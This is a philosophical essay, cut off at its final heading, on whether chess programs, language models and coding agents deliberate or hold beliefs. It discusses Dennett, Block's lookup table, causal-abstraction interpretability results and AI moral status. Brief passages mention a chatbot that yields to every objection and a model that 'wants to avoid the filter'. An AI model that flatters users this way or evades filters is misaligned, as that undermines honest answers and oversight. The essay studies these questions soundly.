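Suppose a program plays 1,000 moves, each time choosing from 32 legal ones. A complete list takes five bits per move, or 5,000 bits. Suppose also that "it plays what a strong player would play" predicts 80% of the moves. An observer who relies on this description needs to record only where it fails and what the program played instead. The shortest such record averages

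−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 log₂ 31 ≈ 1.71 bits per move

or about 1,710 bits in total. The description saves nearly 3,300 bits, so it captures a real pattern if stating it costs less than that. The phrase "a strong player" conceals a great deal of chess knowledge, which is expensive to state, but an observer can reuse that knowledge to predict every other strong program.

Not everything passes the test. Dung, who adopts it for the simplest kind of goal, points out that saying a pocket calculator wants the right answer doesn't improve anyone's predictions. The test can also justify more than one description of the same system. Dennett accepted that two observers might describe the same behaviour differently, one simply but with many errors, the other in more detail and with few, and that there might be no further fact about who was right. If "it deliberates" and "it has good habits"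 predicted a program's play equally well, he could accept both.

### What "deliberates" predicts

If Jill prefers soup to salad, she will probably order the soup again tomorrow. If she deliberates about lunch, we can also predict things that don't follow from her preference. She will switch to salad on hearing that the soup contains something she is allergic to, and switch back if the kitchen agrees to leave it out. Learning the waiter's name will make no difference. If she has to order in a hurry, she is more likely to forget to ask about the ingredients.

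Suppose ten considerations bear on Jill's choice, and each may or may not hold. They can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and an observer who describes only her preferences has to list one for each combination. An observer who says that she weighs the considerations needs only ten weights, provided that her choices follow the sum of the weights for the considerations that hold. By Dennett's standard, the shorter description captures something real about her.

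A program that adds up scores would also fit those ten weights, so they distinguish deliberation from a fixed preference but not from scoring. Distinguishing it from scoring requires predictions about what happens *during* the choice. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) proposes such tests for both people and machines. One test supplies new information partway through a task and checks whether the solver revises its approach. Another disputes the solver's current answer and checks whether it addresses the objection or gives in. If a chatbot gives in to every objection, good or bad, describing it as agreeing with whoever spoke last predicts its answers more simply than describing it as deliberating.

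Saying that the three-move chess program "deliberates" predicts little about it. If the opponent's queen is pinned, so that the dangerous check is illegal, a well-trained network will raise the score of the first move, but "it plays the move it rates highest" already explains the resulting choice. The program takes in each position whole, so no consideration can arrive partway through a pass, and nobody can tell it that the opponent is tired. A language model accepts any consideration that someone can put into words, at almost any point, so "deliberates" might predict enough about it to justify using the word.

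### Beliefs and desires in language models

Whether a language model deliberates in this sense depends partly on whether it has beliefs and desires to deliberate with. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), call Dennett's position *interpretationism* and ask whether language models meet its conditions. They argue that a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires, in reply to the doubt that models only produce text, which may seem too little to count as action. They also cite an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. An earlier version of ChatGPT offered more as proposer after playing the responder. A later version did not, but it asked for less as responder after playing the proposer.

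Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other tools, provide more evidence. They break a task into parts, write code across several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. They often write out a plan and then follow it. An interpretationist can naturally say that such an agent believes certain things about the code, wants to satisfy the user's request and intends to carry out its current plan.

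Goldstein and Levinstein list three complications: users set the agent's goals, each session starts without memory of the last, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies that depend on the prompt. The first should not trouble an interpretationist much, because taking goals from a client does not make an accountant less predictable. The second no longer applies to every agent. Richardson and colleagues describe some that store what happened in earlier sessions, but deny that looking up old notes amounts to learning from experience. The third is more serious, because if a list of separate tendencies predicts an agent better than a set of goals does, interpretationists have no grounds for attributing the goals.

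For the same reason, Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat may be instability: slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behaviour. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so the agent playing chess today has no interest in yesterday's poem. But then a thousand conversations would need a thousand sets of desires, and the description would be much less economical. Another reply is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the variation. That description would be economical if it ruled out some behaviour, but it predicts nothing if whatever a model writes counts as an attempt to please.

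Zhou and Ackerman's essay-writing experiment also fits badly with attributing desires, because "it wants this outcome" predicted the models' choices correctly but their effort wrongly. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires. They expect the question to be easier for philosophers who think having beliefs and desires requires internal states with a particular role, because researchers can examine everything inside a model, while the evidence from its behaviour is still limited.

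### Shanahan's warning about words

People say that a phone "thinks" they are in the car park, which is harmless because nobody takes it literally. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, accepts this everyday use of the intentional stance. He warns that language models are different because they behave so much like people that "knows", "believes" and "thinks" no longer sound like shorthand.

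In Shanahan's example, Alice asks her friend Bob and then a simple chatbot which country lies south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Bob understands that Alice is asking a question and what she wants to know, and he could look the answer up or argue about it. The model inside the chatbot produces words that are likely to follow the question, and it has no means of checking them against the world. Shanahan finds it harder to decide whether models reason, because the validity of a logical inference does not depend on what the sentences are about, so a model's lack of contact with Rwanda is no objection. But people can trust a theorem-proving program because its computation follows the structure of the proof. They can't trust a model that imitates written arguments in the same way unless someone finds a mechanism inside it that works like the program's. He therefore thinks that, at least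 for reasoning, predicting a model's output is not enough to justify the description.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects some readers' interpretation that he thinks a language model is just a predictor of words and could never have beliefs. He says he is interested in how people use words, and that "belief" becomes more appropriate as a system gains abilities such as seeing images, searching the web, running code or controlling a robot. For him, the word is originally used in situations such as when someone asks whether a pot is full, and another person looks and then changes what she says or does.

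This is close to the test for deliberation, in which a new consideration changes the choice. The chatbot in the Burundi example could not pass that test using information it gathered itself. A coding agent that runs a software test, sees it fail and rewrites its plan is doing something like looking into the pot, although it is examining files.

### A table that plays perfectly

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that would pass every behavioural test of intelligence without being intelligent. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would converse as well as its programmers could, yet Block compares its intelligence to that of a toaster. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent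 depends on how the system produces it.

Noughts and crosses is small enough for anyone to build a machine of this kind. The game has 5,478 reachable positions, including the empty board. The game is over in 958 of them, so the table needs a move for the other 4,520. A programmer can fill in the table by working backwards from the finished games. It takes up less than ten kilobytes, and a machine that follows it never loses.

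The machine looks up one entry for each move, and the entries have no influence on one another. Any weighing happened when the programmer filled in the table. Suppose the squares are numbered from 1 to 9, row by row from the top left. If X holds squares 1 and 2, O holds 5 and it is O's turn, the table gives 3, which blocks the top row. If X also holds 9 and O also holds 4, the table gives 6, which completes O's middle row and wins. An observer would naturally say that O first saw the threat, and then saw that it could win without blocking. Although the machine weighed nothing, that description predicts both moves, and the choice changed when a new consideration appeared.

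A defender of the predictive view can ask for more varied tests. Suppose the players agree that whoever gets three in a row now loses. A person adapts, and so would a program with look-ahead once someone reversed the sign of its scores, but the table still lists the moves for completing rows. Describing the table as deliberating therefore leads to false predictions as soon as the game changes. Block can answer by adding a second table for the new rules and a third for the next variation, because for any finite set of tests there is a table that passes them all.

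Dennett replied that no such machine could exist for a demanding test, because the tables grow too fast. If a conversation runs to 200 words and ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there are 10²⁰⁰ conversations to store, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that converses well has to work out most of its replies. Block had anticipated this objection and answered that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and that a machine that is impossible only in practice is still a counterexample to that claim. Block seems right about the definition, but Dennett's reply shows that broad success is good evidence of something other than a table. The reply doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, where the table exists, though Dennett could say that the game involves too narrow a range of behaviour to support talk of deliberation.

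The chess network is not a lookup table like Block's, since chess has more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions, far more than the network has parameters. Smaller networks can start out much like such a table. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a network that Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained to add numbers that wrap around, as on a clock face. At first it answered every sum in its training set correctly but did poorly on new sums. With much more training it learned a general method, did well on new sums and then lost the parts that had stored answers. Its answers to the training sums stayed the same, but tests on new sums were enough to show that the network had changed.

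### Whether process makes the intelligence

Richardson and colleagues agree with Block that the process matters, and they make it part of their definition of intelligence. They hold that intelligence consists in attempting, failing and revising, and that the finished answer is only a trace of this activity. In their view, a scientist who drops one model after another as the data contradict each one is exercising intelligence throughout, and so is a swarm of honeybees that compares nest sites before settling on one. Looking up a stored answer involves none of this activity, so Block's machine does not count as intelligent, however well it talks.

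They call two systems *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they share seven features of process, including revision after failure, response to feedback and engagement with uncertainty. Brains and computers can realise these features in different ways. A solver with a fuller process can score higher on this scale even if its answer is worse. For example, a child who thinks hard about noughts and crosses but loses would score higher than a lookup table that plays perfectly.

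Richardson and colleagues' example of weak equivalence, meaning good prediction without the same process, is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's behaviour in new tasks better than models built for those tasks. But it often goes on matching people's usual choices when the instructions are missing or misleading, which suggests that it does not use the meaning of the instructions. A follower of Dennett can point out, though, that researchers discovered this difference by changing the instructions and watching what Centaur did. Most of Richardson and colleagues' own tests also score behaviour, though over the whole course of a task.

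The disagreement is therefore real only when a system produces the signs of a process without the process, as a table would if its entries included false starts and second thoughts. Richardson and colleagues say that such a system *displays* a feature without carrying it out. They support their definition partly by observing that nobody learns to paint by studying finished paintings, but that observation is about learning and has the same weakness as Kempt and Lavie's comparison with children. Block's table is a better argument for the definition, and it works equally well against the claim that a machine deliberates whenever the description predicts its choices.

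### Moral weight

If a system deliberates, people might be able to wrong it, and it seems odd that this should depend on whether it is convenient to describe the system that way. A being that could calculate the path of every particle could predict what people do without mentioning beliefs or wants, but people would still matter. Dennett would say that such a being had missed a pattern that exists anyway, and Dung also treats these patterns as objective. This answers the charge that the description is merely convenient, but it does not explain why the pattern should matter morally. Nobody wrongs the noughts-and-crosses machine by deleting its table, even though it also behaves as if it wanted to win.

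Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, therefore look for a more demanding kind of agency. They ask whether an AI system could soon be a *moral patient*, a being that matters for its own sake. One of their arguments combines a normative premise with a descriptive one. The normative premise is that *robust agency*, the pursuit of goals through certain kinds of mental state, is enough to make something a moral patient, even without conscious experience. The descriptive premise is that some computations are enough for robust agency and will exist in AI systems by about 2035. They claim only a realistic possibility that both premises are true. Someone who gave the normative premise a 20% chance, and the descriptive premise a 30% chance if the normative one was true, would give both together a 6% chance, which might still justify some precautions.

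They distinguish three levels of robust agency:

- An *intentional agent* pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions.
- A *reflective agent* can also endorse or reject its own beliefs, desires and intentions.
- A *rational agent* can also ask whether they are justified, and adopt principles as rules of conduct.

Intentional agency involves no reflection. Reflective agency involves attitudes towards one's own attitudes, but only rational agency explicitly requires assessing reasons. Hobbes's horse might be an intentional agent, while Korsgaard's deliberator, who asks whether an impulse gives her a reason to act, is a rational agent.

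Long and colleagues give a different moral argument for each level. An intentional agent has desires, and on some theories its life goes better when they are satisfied, whether or not it feels anything. They mention the view that frustrating a dead person's wishes can harm her. A reflective agent's desires are its own in a fuller sense, because it has endorsed them. Rational agents can make agreements with one another, and the Kantian tradition holds that they deserve respect. Long and colleagues add that some Kantians, including Korsgaard, now base moral standing on sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain. So Korsgaard does not base moral standing on the kind of reflection she requires for deliberation.

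The case of the dead is weaker support than it looks, because the dead were once conscious. Someone can accept that breaking a promise to a dead person harms her, and still deny that anything could harm a system that never felt anything. The argument needs a case where a desire matters even though its owner could never have experienced anything, and people's intuitions about such cases differ.

Later papers disagree on the same point. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) treats agency and desire as possible grounds on which an AI without consciousness might be a moral patient. *Artificial Persons* (2026) goes further, arguing that even systems stipulated to have no experience of any kind could in principle qualify as persons. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), however, holds that minimal agency does not necessarily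 confer moral status, which philosophers generally take to require consciousness. The disagreement is mostly about the normative premise, so a better test of whether a network deliberates would not settle it, though it would bear on the descriptive premise.

Responsibility is a separate question, because a being that others can wrong is not necessarily one they can blame. The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* argues that "the model wants to avoid the filter" may predict what a model does without showing that anyone is responsible for it. A reply to the post adds that a language model cannot make amends or pay a penalty. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) observes that corporations and states have legal agency without conscious experience, so responsibility may not require it, at least in law. Whether or not a corporation deliberated, a court can fine it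 because it has money and continues to exist after the verdict.

### Degrees of agency

Dung avoids a single verdict by grading agency on five dimensions. Applying his criteria to three systems gives roughly the following profiles.

| Dimension | What it involves | Noughts-and-crosses table | Chess program with look-ahead | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking some states and avoiding others; at a higher level, choosing by the value of predicted outcomes | Minimal | Higher | At least minimal |
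| Autonomy | Starting to act without prompting; at a higher level, learning instead of relying on built-in knowledge | None | Little | Some, once it has a task |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without help | Only the board | Only the board | Files and programs |
| Planning | Using learned means to reach later goals | None | A few moves ahead | Many steps |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on reasons | None | None | Disputed |

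Dennett's test appears here only at the lowest level of goal-directedness. Butlin counts the higher level as acting for reasons. Dung's own stricter standard for acting for reasons appears under "intentionality".

On this account, one system has more agency than another only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The coding agent clearly has more than the table. Whether it has more than the chess program depends on whether the coding agent also chooses by predicting outcomes. If it doesn't, neither system ranks above the other. People who disagree about whether the chess program deliberates may accept the same profile of it and disagree only about which dimension "deliberates" refers to.

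The profile also helps with the moral question, although Dung does not commit to the view that agency is enough for moral status. In his view, minimal goal-directedness cannot be enough, because it does not show that a system's interests matter to it. Planning would give a system interests in its own future, which might count against destroying it if its interests counted at all. A system's capacity to endorse its interests on reflection is a more plausible reason why they would count. People still have to decide whether they may delete a particular system, and a profile does not provide a threshold for that decision.

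Researchers can place a system on several of these dimensions by observing its behaviour. To tell whether it chooses by predicted outcomes, for example, they can remove a reward and see whether its choices change at once, as in the two-room experiment. Reflection is harder to detect, because a language model can write about its reasons without assessing them. For this dimension, Dung would combine behavioural tests with methods that track what a system represents internally.

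## Whether being unable to inspect the process changes the description

Anyone with the files can print all 270 million parameters of the largest chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained, but reading them would not explain why a move scores 0.62. It may follow that "it compares preferences" is the most anyone can truthfully say about the program. That depends on what people are unable to inspect, and on whether the network has no further reason for the score or people just don't know it.

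### What a trained network hides

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) explains that, under this definition, a process is opaque when a scientist cannot know all the factors that matter for judging its results. A pocket calculator is not opaque merely because its user does not know the voltage in each wire, since she does not need to know it to judge the answer. The chess network is opaque because people cannot survey the steps that lead from the position to the score, which are the details that matter for judging it.

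Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of algorithms, pointed out that opacity also depends on the observer. Wood and Rebera (2026) build on her work in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They call a system opaque *in practice* if a person could understand it but lacks the training or the time, and opaque *in principle* if no human is in a position to understand it. They think systems trained on large datasets are nearly always opaque in both ways. However, the two kinds are hard to tell apart. Leela Chess Zero's misjudged checkmate would have looked as impenetrable as the rest of the network before Lin and colleagues traced the error to one pawn.

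Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, which the chess program has to different degrees.

| Kind of transparency | What a person has to know | The line of code that picks the largest score | The trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | The high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs | Known | Mostly unknown |
| Structural | How the code or the parameters carry out those rules | Known | Mostly unknown |
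| Run | What happened on one occasion, with the actual machine and data | Easy to record | Easy to record as numbers, hard to interpret |

The trained network therefore lacks the first two kinds of transparency, although nothing about it is secret. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, add that the *training* of a network is transparent in both respects. Students in a first course on machine learning often write the training procedure themselves.

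There are four arguments from this opacity to the claim that a network does not deliberate. The first is that nobody knows the network's algorithm, so it does not deliberate. The second is that no algorithm exists at the level where deliberation would occur. The third is that a deliberator must have access to its own steps. The fourth is that we should say only that the network compares preferences until there is evidence that it deliberates.

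### When nobody knows the algorithm

Duede and Davey come close to making the simplest of these arguments when they discuss the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 finite graphs and had a computer check them, which took more than a month. No mathematician can survey the whole calculation, but Appel and Haken knew what their program was doing at each point because it checked the graphs as they would have, only faster.

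Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network that learns from examples to recognise whether a graph can be coloured with four colours. It has never made a mistake, and it classifies all 1,834 graphs as four-colourable. Since nobody can tell which algorithm the network has learned, they deny that it has "performed any sort of reasoning for us".

The words "for us" are essential. Duede and Davey ask whether people can gain mathematical knowledge from the network on purely rational grounds, as they can from a program that automates their own reasoning. It is plausible that they cannot, and that the network's perfect record gives them only the kind of support that a reliable instrument gives. Without "for us", the sentence would mean that the network did not reason, which the argument does not establish. That conclusion would require assuming that whatever people cannot identify does not occur.

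Another of their examples, borrowed from the philosopher Tyler Burge, shows why this assumption is wrong. A mathematical genius gives explanations that nobody else can follow. Her colleagues may trust her because she has so often been right, but they do not share her grounds. It would be absurd for them to conclude that she does not reason. They know less than she does about how she reached the theorem, but their ignorance does not change how she reached it.

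If being unable to inspect a process changed its description, the same system could deliberate for one observer and not for another. Burrell's point makes this consequence hard to avoid, because a network is more opaque to a visitor than to researchers who have spent months on it. A network could also start to deliberate when someone published a paper about it, without any change in its parameters. Duede describes how mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from a list of geometric properties. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The mathematicians then measured how strongly its accuracy depended on each geometric property and found three that mattered most. The network had already relied on those three before anyone measured their effect.

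In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) asks whether the parts of a network stand for particular features of the world. He rightly says that opacity prevents people from establishing this directly but does not show that the parts lack such meanings, so other evidence is needed. Likewise, opacity is a reason to suspend judgment about whether a network deliberates, but not a reason to conclude that it only compares preferences.

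People can also trust a result without knowing how it was produced. Duede and Davey point out that a language model could write a proof too long for any human to read, and that a simple, transparent program could check it line by line. Mathematicians would then know that the theorem is true, but no more than before about how the model found the proof. The question of whether the model deliberated would therefore remain open.

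### Whether there is an algorithm to find

Perhaps nobody has found the algorithm because there is none. The network multiplies and adds hundreds of millions of numbers, and perhaps no part of this computation corresponds to considering a reply and rejecting a move. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, describes systems whose steps interact in such complicated ways that nobody can trace their joint effects to particular causes. If the network is such a system, better instruments would not help, because the difficulty comes from the network itself.

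A network's arithmetic alone does not show whether it deliberates or only compares preferences, because a description can be true of a whole system and of none of its parts, as with Sourbut's ant colony. Answering the question requires a test of whether the network carries out a proposed algorithm. The leading candidate is *causal abstraction*, which matches the network's internal states to the algorithm's steps and intervenes on them to check whether they behave alike.

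Suppose someone proposes that the chess network first works out whether the opponent has a queen check that wins a knight, and lowers the move's score if so. To test this, the researcher picks out the activity in one layer that supposedly carries this yes-or-no answer. She then needs two inputs, which *Parasite Features* (2026) calls the *base* and the *source*. The move scores 0.62 in the base, where the queen is pinned and the check is illegal, and 0.40 in the source, where the check is legal. She runs the network on the base, replaces the chosen activity with the corresponding activity from the source, and lets the remaining layers finish.

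If the proposal is right, the score should fall to about 0.40, even though the check is illegal on the board that the network received. She repeats this with many pairs of positions and calculates how often the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction, a proportion called the *interchange intervention accuracy*. The test is stricter than training a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's activity, because a layer can contain information that later layers don't use.

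The hard part is picking out the activity. A network often spreads one piece of information over many neurons, so researchers first translate a layer's activity into a new set of variables, using a reversible function called an *alignment map*. The simplest maps are linear, which is like looking at the same activity from a different angle. More powerful maps are themselves neural networks.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unlimited maps the test is worthless. Under five assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is a perfect match for any network that solves it:

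- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the fact that a layer's activity identifies the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute from that activity whatever the proposed algorithm would have computed by that point. When the researcher changes a step, the map translates the change back into some pattern of activity that produces the required output. The map therefore does the computing that the algorithm attributes to the network, much as Block's programmers had worked out his conversation machine's replies. The network only has to represent different inputs differently and be able to produce every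 answer.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a language model has to continue "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and outputs the other name. With an elaborate map, the algorithm fitted language models perfectly before any training, when their parameters were still random and they could not do the task. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but with an eight-layer map the algorithm fitted it almost perfectly throughout. With a linear map, the fit came close to perfect only once the model had finished training.

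### Several algorithms in a tiny network

Even without such powerful maps, more than one algorithm can fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks and examined them exhaustively. One network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed the logical function XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this:

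(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The researchers searched for the network's method in two ways. First, they listed every part of the network that could compute XOR without the rest. They found 85 such parts, each with about 536 consistent interpretations as a circuit of logical steps. Second, they took two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network's activity matched the algorithm's steps under every intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The two searches produced 45,702 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons, most of them incompatible with one another.

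Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. A chess network is much larger than these, but it also has to handle an enormous variety of positions, so it is hard to tell from such small examples how many explanations it would have. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large networks has to show why.

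*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects Sutter and colleagues' theorem to a similar, older problem in philosophy, raised by Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992. If a physical system runs a program whenever someone can pair its states with the program's states, then nearly everything runs nearly every program. Searle said that the wall behind him must implement a word processor on this definition. The theorem shows that even a test based on interventions can fail if the translation between the system and the program is flexible enough. Most philosophers had expected that requiring the right causes and the right responses to changes would solve the problem.

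The results show that too many algorithms pass the test, not that the chess network has no algorithm. A sceptic could answer that if the network fits a look-ahead search only as well as it fits every other algorithm, there is no fact about whether it searches. But responding to patterns is an algorithm too, so by the same reasoning there is no fact about whether the network merely does that, and the argument cannot support the claim that it *only* compares preferences.

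### What would restore a definite answer

The most direct remedy is to limit the maps. Sutter and colleagues say that their theorem does not apply if the maps are restricted to linear ones, which a researcher can do if she has good reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly. But there is evidence that networks store some features nonlinearly, and a linear test would miss those. A researcher who allows more complicated maps to find them risks finding whatever she is looking for. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these two risks. Linear maps also prevent only the extreme result that every algorithm fits. Several algorithms can fit even under restrictive conditions, as they do in the tiny networks.

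Testing a map on new cases is a better check. In the mango task, the elaborate maps failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, because they had learned facts about particular names rather than a general correspondence between the network and the algorithm. A random, untrained network is also a useful control. If a map fits it as well as it fits the trained network, the fit is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

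Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, so that anyone who leaves out a part has to show that it makes no difference. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different account for having one more step. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) instead assumes that many of the network's small parts do similar jobs. It proves that, if this assumption holds, a particular method recovers a genuine higher-level description.

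Judging only whether a description fits or does not fit may also be too crude. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that causal abstraction does not allow for explanations that are partly right. A chess network might work out the opponent's reply in forcing positions and rely on patterns in other positions, and an all-or-nothing test would reject both descriptions.

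Deciding whether the network deliberates may not require identifying a unique algorithm. For the XOR network, nobody can say whether it computes "A and B" along the way, since one formula includes that step and the other does not. But both formulas use both inputs, so the network takes both into account. Similarly, if every account of the chess network that passes the checks includes a step that evaluates the position after the opponent's reply, then the network looks ahead, whichever account is correct. If only some of them include it, whether the network looks ahead has no definite answer at present, and may never have one. This approach helps most with views on which deliberation is a broad kind of process, such as predicting the results of several options. Applying a view with more specific requirements, such as a state of taking one thing to support another, would require the remaining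 accounts to agree on much more.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* points out that someone who adds such constraints has to justify them by more than what interventions reveal. The justification may have to appeal to the explanation's purpose. An engineer who wants to prevent a blunder can accept any of several accounts that predict it. Someone who wants to know whether the network deliberated can't accept just any of them, because they may disagree about whether it did.

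### How well people know their own choices

One might also think that a deliberator must know what it is weighing. The chess network would not meet this requirement, because it has no access to its own steps. The requirement is independent of how much engineers know about the system. Builders could understand a network that has no information about itself, while a secretive person may know her own reasons well.

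If deliberation requires access to *all* the steps behind a choice, people do not meet the requirement. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly about it, almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

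In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named a detergent. Those who had learned this pair were more likely to say "Tide". Across several such pairs, the proportion of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students said they had named Tide because it was the best-known brand, or because their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often do not observe the causes of their choices and instead offer whatever explanation seems plausible. They noted that outsiders who only hear the situation described tend to give the same explanations.

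In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials, or at most 26% counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. In the other trials, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing features that the chosen face lacked. One participant mentioned liking earrings, though the woman they had chosen wore none.

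The researchers call this *choice blindness*, and it extends beyond faces. In 2010 they had 180 supermarket customers taste jams and smell teas, then gave them the rejected sample as if it were their favourite. The customers detected no more than a third of the swaps. In a 2012 survey of moral opinions, a trick questionnaire reversed some of the answers 160 people had given, and 69% failed to notice at least one of two reversals. Many then argued for the opposite of what they had just said.

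People sometimes conclude too much from these experiments. A shopper may correctly report that she chose a pair because it felt finer, without knowing that its position made it feel that way. She still weighed its fineness, even though its position affected how she weighed it. The face experiments test whether people notice a swap, and someone who misses it may still have had reasons when she chose. People's access to how they made a choice can also improve. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, an interviewer helped participants describe in detail how they had made some of their choices, and participants then detected 80% of the swaps involving those choices.

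A more reasonable requirement is that a deliberator have access to the considerations, but not necessarily to the mechanism that weighs them. Jill can tell a friend that the salt in the soup worried her without knowing how her brain weighed the salt against the taste. People often meet this requirement, particularly when they work something out in steps, on paper or aloud. The chess network does not meet it, because it cannot retrieve or report any fact about the position that affected the score. A language model can produce such a report, but experiments are needed to determine whether the report accurately describes the process.

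This makes the argument from access a good argument about some systems, but it depends little on opacity. The chess network cannot use any information about its own reasons, which counts against saying that it deliberates. People can discover this limitation from the program's design, even if they understand little about its layers.

### The charge of a double standard

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that it may be unfair to demand more of machines than of people. They held that human decisions depend on hunches, impressions and motives that the decider may not know about, and that people then invent respectable reasons. A judge who refuses bail can explain why in terms of beliefs and aims, but nobody asks what happened in her neurons. They concluded that the same kind of explanation should be enough for algorithms.

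Peters calls this the *equal opacity argument* and rejects it. In his view, people who give a reason commit themselves to thinking and acting accordingly, rather than only reporting what is already in their minds, and others criticise them if they don't follow through. Suppose a recruiter says she turned down an applicant for lack of experience, although the real cause was something else. If she then hires someone with even less experience, her colleagues will object. To avoid this, she has to start treating experience as important, so the reason she gave becomes one of the causes of her later decisions.

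Experiments on choice blindness offer some support. Peters cites a follow-up in which participants who saw the same faces again tended to pick the one they had mistakenly defended, not the one they had first chosen. In another experiment, Strandberg and colleagues found that people who received false feedback about their political opinions still held the altered opinion a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it. So explanations that were false when people gave them can predict what those people do next.

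Peters contrasts this with the programs that engineers attach to an opaque system to explain its decisions. One widely used method, LIME, slightly changes an input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. It might report that a system predicted reoffending because of a person's age, when the system had used ethnicity and the two were correlated in the records. The explanation has no effect on the system, so the error remains until a programmer corrects it.

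Peters was writing about systems in which the part that explains cannot affect the part that decides. That is a real difference between a chess network with an explaining program attached and a person, but it less clearly separates language models from people. When a model writes a reason before its answer, the reason can at least influence the decision.

Peters is also cautious about people, claiming only that their decisions are *sometimes* more transparent. He knows of no study that compares how well the two kinds of explanation predict behaviour. He relies partly on the inference that people usually live up to their stated reasons, since they rarely accuse one another of inconsistency. This inference is weak because if people can defend the opposite of their own opinion without noticing, their colleagues may fail to notice smaller lapses.

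The timing of an explanation matters more when the question is whether someone deliberated. The recruiter's explanation on Monday may guide her choices on Tuesday, but it does not show that she weighed experience when she turned the applicant down. Similarly, a person who defends a choice between faces that she never made can start to reason consistently about faces afterward. Peters has shown why people's reasons deserve some trust as predictions of what they will do, but has left open how many of their past choices resulted from deliberation.

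Peters adds that an expert's opaque intuitions often began as careful thought. A doctor learns explicit rules, applies them slowly and, after years of practice, sees at once what is wrong with a patient. Her quick judgment is opaque even to her, but it developed from explicit reasoning. Peters denies that machine learning gives a system a comparable history. The chess network is a partial exception. Its instant evaluations derive from a search through the consequences of moves, but Stockfish carried out that search and the network learned only from the resulting scores.

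Wood and Rebera defend a kind of human judgment that is hard to inspect. They hold that a person of good character usually sees what a situation calls for without following rules, and that nobody could write this ability down as a procedure. If they are right, the lack of a statable rule can't by itself disqualify a machine, because it would also disqualify the wisest people. They treat machines differently because humans can bear moral responsibility and appreciate what matters in a situation. These are serious reasons, but they would apply equally to a machine whose every step we could inspect.

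### The safer word

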